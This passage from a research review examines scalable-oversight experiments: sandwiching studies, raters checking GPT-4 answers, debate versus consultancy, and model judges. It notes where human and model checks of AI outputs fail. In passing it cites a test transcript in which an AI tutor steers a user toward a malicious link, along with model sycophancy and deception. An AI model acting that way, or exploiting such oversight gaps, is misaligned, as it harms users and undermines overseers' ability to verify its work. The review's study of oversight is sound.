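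The study is a limited test of fixed text. The raters were not experts, and they were allowed to use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Some raters "without help" may therefore have asked a chatbot, which would make the suggestions look less helpful than they were.

### Twenty minutes of research

If raters accept wrong answers because they are rushed, more time and better pay should help. Recchia and colleagues tested this in the second of their two studies. Participants in the first, who chatted with a model, had spent only about seven minutes on each question. For the second, the researchers recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had already done well on a short version of the task. Each freelancer answered 48 questions over several weeks and earned $17.50 per question.

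Every question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban, an artificial language. One asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. Participants went through the same steps each time:

1. They gave a probability for each answer before seeing any help.
2. They read an answer by GPT-4, with its reasoning, knowing that GPT-4 was usually right.
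3. They gave their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI and while recording their screens.
5. They gave their final probabilities.

Half the participants also saw a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For the funeral sentence, the list began with what exactly *klaku* and *krixa* mean. Another question was whether some other translation might be better than both options, and the answer could not help anyone choose between the two.

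The lists did not help. Participants who had them were right 73% of the time and those who did not were right 74% of the time, a difference well within chance. Among the 67 people in the first of the study's two waves, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). Among the 39 in the second, those with the lists did about as well as those without (75% against 74%). People in the second wave earned $15 for each correct answer and could stop early once they were satisfied. Either change, or chance, might explain the difference between the waves.

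A rater who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. Neither group beat that score, despite having about 16 hours of research time per person.

A further ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers or its lists. They also averaged 73%, but their individual scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had help, and two scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of them. The scores of people who saw GPT-4's answers clustered just below 75%, as one would expect if most of them usually sided with the model. This suggests that seeing the fixed answers raised the weakest researchers' scores and lowered those of the strongest, although ten people are too few to be sure, and they were not part of the randomised comparison.

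### How research can increase confidence in a wrong answer

The most worrying result is that participants became even more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after the research. Their confidence had already risen when they read the answers, which is reasonable when an adviser is usually right. The further rise also occurred in the second wave, where a mistake cost the participant $15.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. In the funeral example, GPT-4 also explained the sentence's opening words, which both options shared. Participants who looked up such a statement and found it correct may have become more confident in the conclusion, although the statement had no bearing on which option was right.

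Some increase in confidence would be rational. Suppose an answer makes five claims, all true if the answer is right and exactly one false if it is wrong. A rater starts at 75% confidence and checks three claims chosen at random. All three will hold up if the answer is right, but they will also hold up 40% of the time if it is wrong. If they do, the rater's confidence should rise to 88%, though the answer will sometimes still be wrong.

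But the same rater would find the false claim in the other 60% of wrong answers and reject them. Recchia and colleagues measured confidence in log odds (the logarithm of the probability that the answer is right divided by the probability that it is wrong). On this scale, if a person weighs the evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers must fall on average over many cases, because the large falls outweigh the small rises. In the experiment, participants' confidence in wrong answers rose on average, so they probably missed errors they could have found or gave too much weight to the statements they confirmed. GPT-4 may also have gone wrong on questions where the web misleads people too.

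Participants moved towards GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. The lists of questions reduced this difference, because people with the lists moved towards right answers less than the others did, but towards wrong answers just as much.

Better lists of questions might have worked. Experts who reviewed the lists used thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, the list contained at least one useful question, but participants had to recognise it. Researching the other questions took time and could turn up more true but irrelevant facts.

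The confirmation bias may occur even without a written answer. Recchia and colleagues point out that raters can often guess what a model would claim, for example when judging whether it is telling the truth about being safe. If raters expect the model to be right, that expectation may bias their research in the same way.

Xu and colleagues found a more extreme version of the problem with model-written questions. In another part of their experiment, GPT-5-mini split each item into about nine smaller questions, answered most of them, passed those where its confidence was low to people, and then wrote the final answer. This worked well for questions about long stories. But every final answer was wrong for the 17 test transcripts where the task was to decide whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one of them, an AI tutor chatting about gardening tries to get the user to click on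 a malicious link. GPT-5-mini wrote ten questions about this conversation, covering topics such as weeds, groundcover plants and how to keep cats away, but none about what the tutor was doing.

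## Experiments in which non-experts questioned a model

Raters who write their own questions can pursue whatever looks wrong to them. A person reading the gardening conversation, for example, could have asked about the malicious link, which none of GPT-5-mini's ten questions covered. Two research teams have tested whether non-experts who question a model become more accurate than the model. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people with a chatbot were about ten percentage points more accurate than the chatbot alone, but in 2025, Recchia and colleagues found that people were slightly less accurate than the model they questioned.

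In both experiments, participants answered multiple-choice questions with a model's help. Researchers can therefore compare each participant's final answer with the model's to see how often people catch its mistakes and how often they answer incorrectly when the model is right.

### Ten people and a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used two sets of four-option questions. One was MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from high-school to professional level in subjects such as law and sociology. The other was QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long. Reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had five minutes per question, so they needed the assistant to find the relevant passages.

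A data-labelling company hired ten people, five for each set. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without any help, including web search. The assistant was a language model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. It had the QuALITY story but not the question, so participants decided what to tell it. They could chat however they liked and reset the conversation at any time. They then chose an answer, stated their confidence and saw the correct answer.

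The results below cover eight of the ten participants.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, four answers pooled | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, answering directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the assistant, four answers pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

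The model scored highest when it reasoned through each question 20 times and a second model picked the most promising attempt before the first model answered. People with the assistant beat that score by about ten points on both sets of questions, so they did better than they would have by accepting the model's best answers. However, the model's scores come from the full sets, and the people's come from samples of 100 questions. A score of 75% on 100 questions has a standard error of up to about four points, so chance in which questions were sampled could explain part of the lead, though probably not all of it.

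In each group of five, one person did far better without help than the other four, scoring 84% in the MMLU group and 89% in the QuALITY group. Bowman and colleagues left both out because sandwiching requires participants who lack something the model can supply. That reasoning is sound, and including the two would raise the unaided averages only to about 63% and 57%, still below the model's best. But a fallible assistant could have lowered these two people's scores the most, since each scored higher without it than the average participant did with it. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving them out makes it harder to see cases where the assistant failed to help.

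Showing participants the correct answers is another departure from real oversight, where nobody can supply them. The feedback let participants find out which of their methods worked. It probably didn't inflate their scores much, because their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the questions, unless they learned what they needed in the first few questions. But it meant they didn't have to decide without an answer key whether a method was reliable enough to use, which is a central difficulty of oversight.

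### Confident mistakes

The assistant raised people's confidence as well as their accuracy. On QuALITY, average confidence rose from 38% to 75% and accuracy from 49% to 77%, so people who had underrated themselves now judged their chances about right. On MMLU, confidence rose from 54% to 80% but accuracy only from 57% to 75%. Bowman and colleagues also measured *calibration error*, the average gap between how confident people said they were and how often they were right at that level of confidence. It fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

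Pooling made overconfidence on MMLU worse. The pooled verdict reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 questions, but only 81% of those verdicts were right. The other 16 made up most of the 22 wrong verdicts. The pooling method multiplies the probabilities that the four people gave, which makes sense if they make mistakes independently. But all four had consulted the same assistant, and if it gave them all the same false information, their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. The accuracy figures for MMLU fit this explanation, because pooling added almost nine points for people without the assistant and less than three for people with it. On QuALITY, though, pooling helped people with the assistant much more than people without it.

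Bowman and colleagues print an example of how a participant went wrong. The question was which leadership style got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. In the first of three separate conversations, the participant asked for a general description of the experiment, and the assistant spoke well of democratic leadership. In the second, they asked whether laissez-faire leadership had produced the most work, and the assistant said it had produced the least and democratic leadership the most. In the third, they asked the same about authoritarian leadership, and the assistant said no, because "participative" leadership had done best. The participant chose democratic leadership, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

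This cross-examination was sensible, with a reset before each new question, but it failed for the reason theory predicts: the model made the same mistake in every conversation. The one small clue was that the third reply ranked participative leadership above democratic leadership, which conflicts with the second reply. Noticing this would not have pointed to the right answer, though, because both replies ranked authoritarian leadership lower.

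Bowman and colleagues conclude that their method is not good enough for high-stakes use. They add that questions like these are common on the web, so the assistant had effectively received some training for the task, whereas oversight matters most on tasks unlike those a model was trained on.

### What the transcripts suggest

Recchia and colleagues later obtained the data from this experiment and counted the messages that participants sent. On MMLU, longer conversations tended to end in worse answers, whereas one might expect better answers if careful questioning had produced the gain. Participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they got the answer right and 5.60 when they got it wrong. Each additional message was associated with lower odds of a correct answer (an odds ratio of 0.93). For someone with a 75% chance of being right, five more messages would correspond to a chance of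 about 68%. Participants who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right. A second dataset from Bowman's team showed the same pattern more strongly, with an average of 3.61 messages for right answers, 5.80 for wrong ones, and an odds ratio of 0.85 per message.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. Some simple arithmetic shows how far this could go. Suppose a person either knows an answer or guesses among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 43% of the answers, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 is roughly 0.57. Now suppose they keep those answers and accept the assistant's on the other 57%, and that the assistant is right 57.2% of the time there, as it is overall when it answers directly. Their score is then

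0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

The participants scored 75.4%. The match with the calculation is partly luck, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the model too, the model does better when it reasons first, and people are often mistaken about what they know. But the calculation shows that people can outscore the model by ten points without any skill in detecting its errors, as long as they and the model know different things.

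Another reading is that hard questions took more messages. A participant who got a clear and plausible reply would stop, while one who got muddled replies would keep asking and still often get the question wrong. In that case the extra messages did no harm, and may even have helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a large randomised laboratory trial, has the same ambiguity. Participants who used the models more did not perform better, but people who are struggling may ask for more help.

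The QuALITY results don't show whether people sent fewer messages when they already knew the answer or more when the question was hard. Conversations averaged almost the same number of messages for right and wrong answers (4.53 and 4.54). Both explanations are consistent with this. Nobody knew the stories beforehand, so nearly everyone had to ask, and the five-minute limit left little room for longer conversations on hard questions.

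The reported tests treat about 400 conversations as independent, although they came from only four people and 100 questions, so the p-values somewhat overstate the evidence for the pattern. Because all four people answered each question, the data allow a better test, which would compare short and long conversations about the same question. An experiment that randomly limited the number of messages would be better still.

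### Questions outside the participants' knowledge

To see what questioning adds when people cannot fall back on their own knowledge, Recchia and colleagues ran a new experiment, the first of their two studies. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two options, one from each of the fields in law, surgery and Lojban that the second study also covered. The assistant was a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2023. (The introduction names GPT-4 as the model with 75% accuracy, but the appendix describes tests of GPT-3.5.)

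Before the experiment, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question with a single letter. They chose the questions so that this initial answer was right on exactly three of the four questions each participant got. Participants gave a probability for each option, chatted with the assistant for as long as they wanted, and gave their probabilities again. They could not look anything up, but they could reset the conversation, and a tutorial taught them methods that had seemed to work for Bowman's participants.

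Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation, barely better than chance, and 71% of the time afterwards. The gain was large, but their final accuracy was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by adopting the model's initial answers.

The 192 participants gave 768 answers. The model's initial answer was right in 576 cases and wrong in the other 192. Participants were right in 72 (37.5%) of the cases where the model was initially wrong. Their overall accuracy of 71% means about 545 right answers, so they were also right in about 473 (82%) of the cases where it was initially right. They therefore corrected the model 72 times but ended up wrong about 103 times where it had first been right. By the formula for beating deference, a rater who is right in 82% of the cases where a 75%-accurate model is right must also be right in more than 54% of the cases where it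 is wrong, well above the 37.5% these participants achieved.

The participants showed some ability to tell good answers from bad ones. The average change in log odds would take a participant who began with no opinion to about 82% confidence in the model's answer when it was right, and to about 69% when it was wrong. The gap is modest, and on average people still moved towards the wrong answers. If they started near 50% accuracy on the questions the model got wrong, as they did on the questions overall, the conversations made their verdicts on those questions less accurate.

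### How participants caught the model's mistakes

Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations in which a participant reached the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. Not all of them were successes for questioning:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant found contradictions, pieced together useful facts, or both | 40 |
| The assistant supported the right answer during the chat | 20 |
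| The participant learned nothing useful | 6 |
| The participant seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant | 4 |
| The participant already knew the answer or used an outside source | 2 |

The 40 cases in the top row are good evidence that questioning can expose errors. Ordinary people with little relevant knowledge caught about one in five of the model's mistakes by talking to it. In most of these cases, the contradictions left them with little confidence in the model's answer. With only two options, doubting one answer means favouring the other, so this loss of confidence was nearly enough for them to choose correctly. Doubting a sentence of medical advice does not show a rater what the sentence should have said.

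However, the analysis covers only the conversations that ended well. Participants may have found just as many contradictions in the other 120 cases and failed to act on them. They may also have found contradictions when the model was right at first, and rejected its answer because of them. Without those counts, nobody can say how reliably a contradiction indicated that the model was wrong.

The 20 cases in which the assistant supported the right answer show that the model did not have one fixed answer to each question. It sometimes gave a different answer when a participant asked in their own words or asked again. If it sometimes changed from wrong to right, it probably also changed from right to wrong. Some of the 103 losses may therefore come from participants who accepted what the assistant told them, and the 75% benchmark is not exactly what a fully trusting participant would have scored.

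Recchia and colleagues also doubt that the method will keep working, because looking for contradictions would probably not work on a model that was good at deceiving people.

### Reading both arguments before asking

Before the conversation, half the participants in the same experiment read two fixed arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each option. The instructions pointed out that at least one argument had to contain a flaw, and suggested using the arguments as a starting point for questions.

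This group was right 73% of the time after the conversation, compared with 69% for the group that only chatted. Only the 69% was significantly below the model's 75%. However, in the planned comparison, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much their accuracy improved (p = 0.43), so the result does not establish that the arguments helped.

When the model's initial answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who had not (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating. The likely explanation is that people who had seen a case for each side moved less far towards the model's answer. The average change would take someone with no initial opinion to about 74% confidence in that answer, compared with 83% for people who only chatted. Kenton and colleagues had found something similar with weaker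 models as judges. An opposing argument made these judges more accurate when the main model was wrong, but less accurate when it was right. Recchia and colleagues did not observe that loss of accuracy.

Scepticism had a drawback in this experiment too. The group that read both arguments had a worse Brier score than the group that only chatted with the model (0.376 against 0.329). This score is the average squared error of the probabilities people state, so lower is better. The people who only chatted mostly trusted the model with high confidence. That usually helped their scores because the model was right three times out of four, but it would not have done so with a less reliable model.

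Two-sided text has helped less where raters could not ask questions. It did not help Google DeepMind's raters, and the pairs of answers that Xu and colleagues showed people helped mainly where the model was right, the opposite of the pattern in the experiment with GPT-3.5. The comparison groups may explain this difference. Xu and colleagues compared people who saw both answers with people who had no official help, so the answers mostly gave people the model's knowledge. Everyone in the GPT-3.5 experiment could already get that knowledge by asking, so the arguments added a reason to doubt the model.

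### Why the two teams got different results

Recchia and colleagues think the main difference is what the participants knew, and the arithmetic supports this. A person who scores 55% on two-option questions knows about 10% of the answers and guesses the rest, whereas Bowman's participants knew 43% of the answers on MMLU. Even someone who kept that 10% and accepted the model's answers on the other 90% would score 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75, or 77.5%, only 2.5 points more than the model.

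The participants could not combine their own answers with the model's perfectly, because they were poor judges of what they knew. Before the conversation, when they said they were not just guessing, they were right only 60% of the time. The model was right 75% of the time. A participant who kept an opinion because it felt like more than a guess would usually have done better to accept the model's answer.

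Whether people using a model outperform the model alone also depends on how the model's own accuracy is measured. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had 650 online workers answer MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment while chatting with a model. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o alone scored 49% when it could reply only with a letter and 85% when it could write a normal answer. People who chatted with it scored 70%, 21 points above the first score and 15 below the second.

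The direct answers in Bowman's table come from a letter-only test of this kind, so the 18-point gap on MMLU (57.2% to 75.4%) exaggerates what people added. People's ten-point lead over the model's best method is a fairer measure, because that method let the model reason before answering. The test format does not explain the poor result for GPT-3.5, because the researchers also measured its accuracy with a letter-only test, which should have made it easier to beat.

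Practice may also have mattered. Bowman's participants each had 100 conversations with the assistant and learned after every question whether they had been right to trust it, whereas Recchia's had four conversations and no feedback. The scores of Bowman's participants did not rise much over time, which counts against this explanation, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of practice.

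The QuALITY result is the hardest to explain by deference. The same calculation as for MMLU, using the model's direct answers, predicts a score of about 72%, and participants scored 76.8%. With 100 questions the difference could be chance. But unlike in MMLU and the experiment with GPT-3.5, participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and then search the story for it. This made a false claim about the plot easy to expose, whereas participants could check a false claim about evidence law only against more replies from the same model.

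### Newer models

The assistants in both experiments are far weaker than current models. By 2024, GPT-4o alone scored 84% on MMLU, according to a public leaderboard cited by Chang and colleagues, compared with the 78.0% that Bowman's participants reached with an assistant and pooled answers. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini alone answered 80.6% of a set of harder QuALITY questions correctly, more than the average person with the assistant in 2022. To be useful now, people would have to improve on the answers of a model that already outperforms the earlier teams.

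Chang and colleagues came closest to repeating Bowman's experiment with newer models. They tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The table gives the accuracy of each model when it could write a normal answer, and of people who went straight to a conversation with it.

| Subject | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | Llama alone | People with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
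| Elementary mathematics | 99% | 92% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school mathematics | 85% | 70% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 73% | 52% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 97% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral judgment | 72% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

With GPT-4o, people did significantly worse than the model in every subject except moral judgment. With Llama, they did about as well as the model, except in moral judgment, where they did much better. But the people assigned to Llama got 79% of the moral questions right when they answered alone, so they beat the model there because of what they already knew, and the conversation did not help them. This fits the explanation based on knowledge, in which people improve on a model where they know things it doesn't, and so have fewer chances to improve on a stronger model.

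Stubbornness was only part of why participants ended up wrong. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant ended up wrong although GPT-4o alone had answered the question correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the participant the right answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. Participants had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number that the problem depended on. The website made this more likely by blocking copying and pasting, but people who ask about a problem from memory do the same. Free questioning can therefore lower accuracy before the person makes any judgment, because the model is answering a worse question. Raters avoid some of this risk when the output they ask about is still in the model's context, but the risk returns after a reset.

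Questioning sometimes also improved the model's answers. Some conversations about questions that a model alone nearly always got wrong ended in the right answer. The model supplied that answer in almost half of these conversations, and in about 10% of them it moved from a wrong or unclear answer to the right one.

The assistant helped people far more often than it hurt them. Some participants answered each question alone before chatting about it, then corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. The conversations were therefore better than no help, but most people would have done better still by adopting GPT-4o's own answers.

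As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a sandwiching experiment in which people freely question a model released in 2025 or later. Recchia and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no public test with human judges and a modern frontier model in which any oversight method beat open consultancy. More recent work has mostly stopped studying this setup, and instead changes who asks the questions or replaces the human participants.

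*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) uses the sandwiching design with models such as GPT-5, but has the model question the user. To write a specification for a website, the model divides the task into small decisions and asks the user to choose between options or rank them. With GPT-5, the resulting specifications met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an ordinary conversation did worse than no conversation. These scores measure how well a model finds out what someone wants, which is a different skill from helping that person notice a false statement.

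Another language model also played the user in most of these tests. Zhou and colleagues checked their simulated users against real ones, but the practice is generally risky. When Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o imitate their participants, it greatly overestimated how well people would do because it did not make their mistakes. Training it on real conversations reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests its method with small models as judges, which may not respond as people do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same kind of debate that helped human judges gave weaker models no comparable benefit in most settings and sometimes made them less accurate.

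Studies of what novices can do with a model are more relevant, because real people ask the questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered about 17% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet. The novices with models often scored close to or above the models alone. But total scores don't show whether they caught the models' errors, because people can outscore a model without catching any, as in the MMLU arithmetic.

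## Direct comparisons of questioning and fixed text

The experiments described so far tested questioning and fixed text separately, so comparing their scores gives little evidence about which helps more. Recchia and colleagues tested both, and their participants were right 71% of the time after chatting with a model and 73% or 74% of the time after reading a model's written answer. But the people who read the answer had already done well on a short version of the task, and they spent about 20 minutes searching the web. A direct comparison would keep the task, the model and the kind of rater the same, and change only whether the rater can ask questions.

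The experiment with human raters that comes closest to a direct comparison is in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). It tested both debate and consultancy in a static form, where the judge read a finished transcript, and an interactive form, where the judge took part in the conversation.

### Twenty-one judges and 47 stories

The judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they could not read. The questions came from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues had also used, but each had only two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. The advisers were copies of GPT-4-Turbo that had the whole story. When an adviser quoted the story, a program marked the quotation as verified only if the words appeared there. The judge could therefore see when an adviser made up a quotation, though an adviser could still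 leave out an inconvenient passage.

Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds. In each round, a consultant could write up to 300 words and each of the two debaters up to 150, so judges read at most 900 words of argument in either format. In the interactive forms, the judge could write a question or comment after each of the first two rounds, and the advisers saw it before they wrote again.

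Khan and colleagues began with 30 paid workers. After a week of practice and a week of testing, they kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and explained their verdicts best. Over four weeks, these 21 judged 47 questions, each about a different story, without being told whether they were right. The researchers rotated the four set-ups so that different judges saw the same question in different set-ups. The judges gave 953 verdicts, about 238 in each set-up.

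| Set-up | Who questioned the advisers | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Nobody | 88% |
| Interactive debate | The human judge | 88% |
| Static consultancy | GPT-4-Turbo | About 77% (estimate) |
| Interactive consultancy | The human judge | About 81% (estimate) |

People scored higher with debate than with consultancy in both the static form (p = 0.001) and the interactive form (p = 0.048). The two estimates in the table were calculated from these p-values, assuming equal group sizes and an ordinary two-sided test of proportions. They average 79%, close to the 78% that Khan and colleagues report for consultancy overall. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, so every form helped substantially.

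Judges did equally well in static and interactive debate, which surprised the researchers, who had expected judges to steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. With 238 judgments per form, this result is consistent with a true difference of up to about six points in either direction. In consultancy, judges who asked their own questions seem to have done four or five points better than those who read GPT-4-Turbo's questions. That gap could easily be due to chance, as the data are consistent with anything from a loss of about two points to a gain of about twelve. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than these ranges suggest, because the same judges and stories recur throughout.

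### What the judges' questions were compared with

In static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge then read the whole exchange. Both the static and interactive forms therefore included questions, and the comparison varied who asked them. If GPT-4-Turbo asks questions as well as a person does, the two forms will score the same even if questions are very valuable. The estimated gap measures how much people gain by choosing the questions themselves, which may be much less than the benefit of having questions asked at all.

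Khan and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the questions because they had no comparison group of judges who read three rounds of a consultant's argument uninterrupted by questions.

The comparison within debate isolates the effect of questioning better, since nobody questioned the debaters in the static form. But each debater had an opponent who knew the story and wanted to expose the debater's mistakes. The opponent could quote a sentence that refuted a claim, while the judge, who had not read the story, could only ask whether such a sentence existed. In a survey after an earlier trial, 81% of the judges who replied said they relied mostly on quotations. A judge's questions may therefore add little when a better-informed opponent is already looking for the right quotation.

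The same reasoning suggests that questions should matter more in consultancy, where there is no opponent. The estimates weakly support this. The judge's questions often failed to get the crucial quotation from a consultant defending the wrong answer, and this failure was by far the most common source of error in consultancy.

In the same experiment, human judges who read a static debate, a fixed text that argued both sides, were right 88% of the time. Their accuracy was about seven points higher than that of judges who questioned a single consultant arguing one side, though Khan and colleagues did not test this comparison separately. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by about 11 points in the static form and 7 in the interactive form. Letting judges ask questions added nothing in debate and perhaps four or five points in consultancy.

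In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), human judges assessed statements about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy, which has no opponent.

None of this tests a fixed critique of an output. The judges chose between two short answers, and the advisers defended positions that the researchers had assigned to them. In a static debate about the ibuprofen advice, one adviser would write that the advice is sound, another would write that it is dangerous, and each would reply to the other. A critique would contain only the case against the advice, and its author would usually believe it. Khan and colleagues add that their result depends on verified quotations, because without them a debater on the wrong side could make up a different story. A rater with six paragraphs of medical advice has no verified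 quotations to check a model's claims against.

### Models in place of human judges

Khan and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, which let them use 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo did the questioning in the interactive forms, and several models then gave verdicts from the transcripts. In debate, accuracy fell when GPT-4-Turbo questioned the debaters, and none of the judging models benefited.

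Part of the reason may be that answering the judge left the debaters fewer of their 150 words per round for attacking each other. Extra text can also make judges less accurate by itself. Even with no questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates markedly worse once they went beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about as accurate. Model judges did best after only one or two rounds.

In consultancy, the effect was the opposite. The judge became more accurate when Khan and colleagues extended the exchange to as many as six rounds, with GPT-4-Turbo asking a question before each new reply. They suggest that asking questions makes a model less *sycophantic*, meaning less inclined to agree with whoever it is talking to. As evidence, they report that consultants became less persuasive over the rounds, whether they were defending the right answer or the wrong one.

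Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found sycophancy of this kind in an ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge. It sided with a consultant in 72% of cases, although the consultant was right half the time. The researchers thought this made the judge too easy to exploit, so they retrained it on human verdicts before their main experiment.

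But a judge that agrees with the consultant less often does not necessarily become more accurate. The consultant is right half the time, so if the judge's agreement rate falls by ten points whether the consultant is right or wrong, the judge loses as much accuracy in the first case as it gains in the second. Accuracy rises only if agreement falls more when the consultant is wrong than when it is right.

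Growing scepticism can have that effect without better evidence, if the judge started out so trusting that it accepted even feeble arguments. The available figures suggest that the gain would be tiny. GPT-4-Turbo judges scored 54% in consultancy in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, and Arnesen and colleagues found that judges agreed with the consultant 72% of the time. Together, these figures imply that the judge was right 76% of the time when the consultant was right and 32% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Raising the judge's threshold for agreement until it agreed exactly half the time would lift its accuracy from 54% to just under 55%, assuming that how convincing it finds right and wrong arguments follows two separate bell curves of the same width. The 54% and 72% figures come from experiments with different consultants, so this is only an illustration, but it suggests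 that a judge this poor at telling right arguments from wrong ones cannot gain much by becoming less agreeable.

Any larger improvement must come from better evidence, such as a bad reply to a question from a consultant defending the wrong answer. But more rounds also gave the consultant more chances to quote the story, and the judge might have benefited from the extra quotations even if nobody had asked for them. Longer consultancies without questions would separate the effect of questioning from the effect of extra quotations, but Khan and colleagues do not report any.

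GPT-4-Turbo also judged the transcripts from the human experiment. It was about as overconfident about consultancies when a person had asked the questions as when another copy of GPT-4-Turbo had. The human questions do not seem to have drawn out anything that made it easier for the model to recognise a wrong consultant.

### One critique without any questions

Later work with model judges has mostly dropped questioning and studied what a second advocate adds. Arnesen and colleagues tested *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads one case for each answer and neither author has seen the other's case. This closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Double consultancy involved no questions or rebuttals, so most of debate's advantage in that experiment came from giving the judge two fixed texts to compare.

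*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to testing a fixed critique. A strong model wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In open consultancy, the strong model defended its own solution. In debate, a critic also examined the solution and said whether it agreed. The critic could choose its side, unlike Khan's debaters. In preliminary trials with one model, letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy, so the main experiment omitted them.

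Each judge's score was its macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge cannot score well by accepting everything. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. It made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, the share of incorrect solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected about as many correct ones as before. A developer would want a critique to have this effect, but the human studies of fixed text rarely found it.

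The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, the judges did no worse.

In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the solution far less often once it had a critique to read, and it summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony without testing whether it was correct. Five pairings are too few to show which of these two problems mattered more.

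These results may not carry over to people. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found no difference in accuracy between debate and consultancy, although people did better with debate in both experiments described above. A false bug report is also easy to expose by tracing the program on the input it names, whereas most of the texts that people rate can't be tested so decisively.

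### Explanations in a chat window and on a dashboard

Researchers in a neighbouring field, *explainable AI* (XAI), have compared conversation with fixed explanations more directly. They try to show people why a model made a particular prediction, for example by listing which facts about a loan applicant counted most. The models are usually simple predictors that work from a table of numbers, and the explanations are traditionally charts on a dashboard. Since 2022, researchers have added chatbots that answer questions about the prediction.

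An early and influential result strongly favoured conversation. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with training in machine learning ten questions about a model that predicts diabetes. Each person answered five using a chatbot and five using a popular dashboard, in random order. A typical question was whether glucose affected a certain patient's prediction more than age did.

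Healthcare workers answered 86% of the questions with the chatbot and got 92% of those right, compared with 75% and 66% with the dashboard. If unanswered questions count as failures, their success rate was 79% with the chatbot and 49% with the dashboard. The difference was larger for people trained in machine learning, who succeeded 94% of the time with the chatbot and 46% with the dashboard. The median time per question was 76 seconds with the chatbot and 159 seconds with the dashboard. When asked about their confidence, 78% of the healthcare workers and 69% of those trained in machine learning said they were more confident in their answers with the chatbot.

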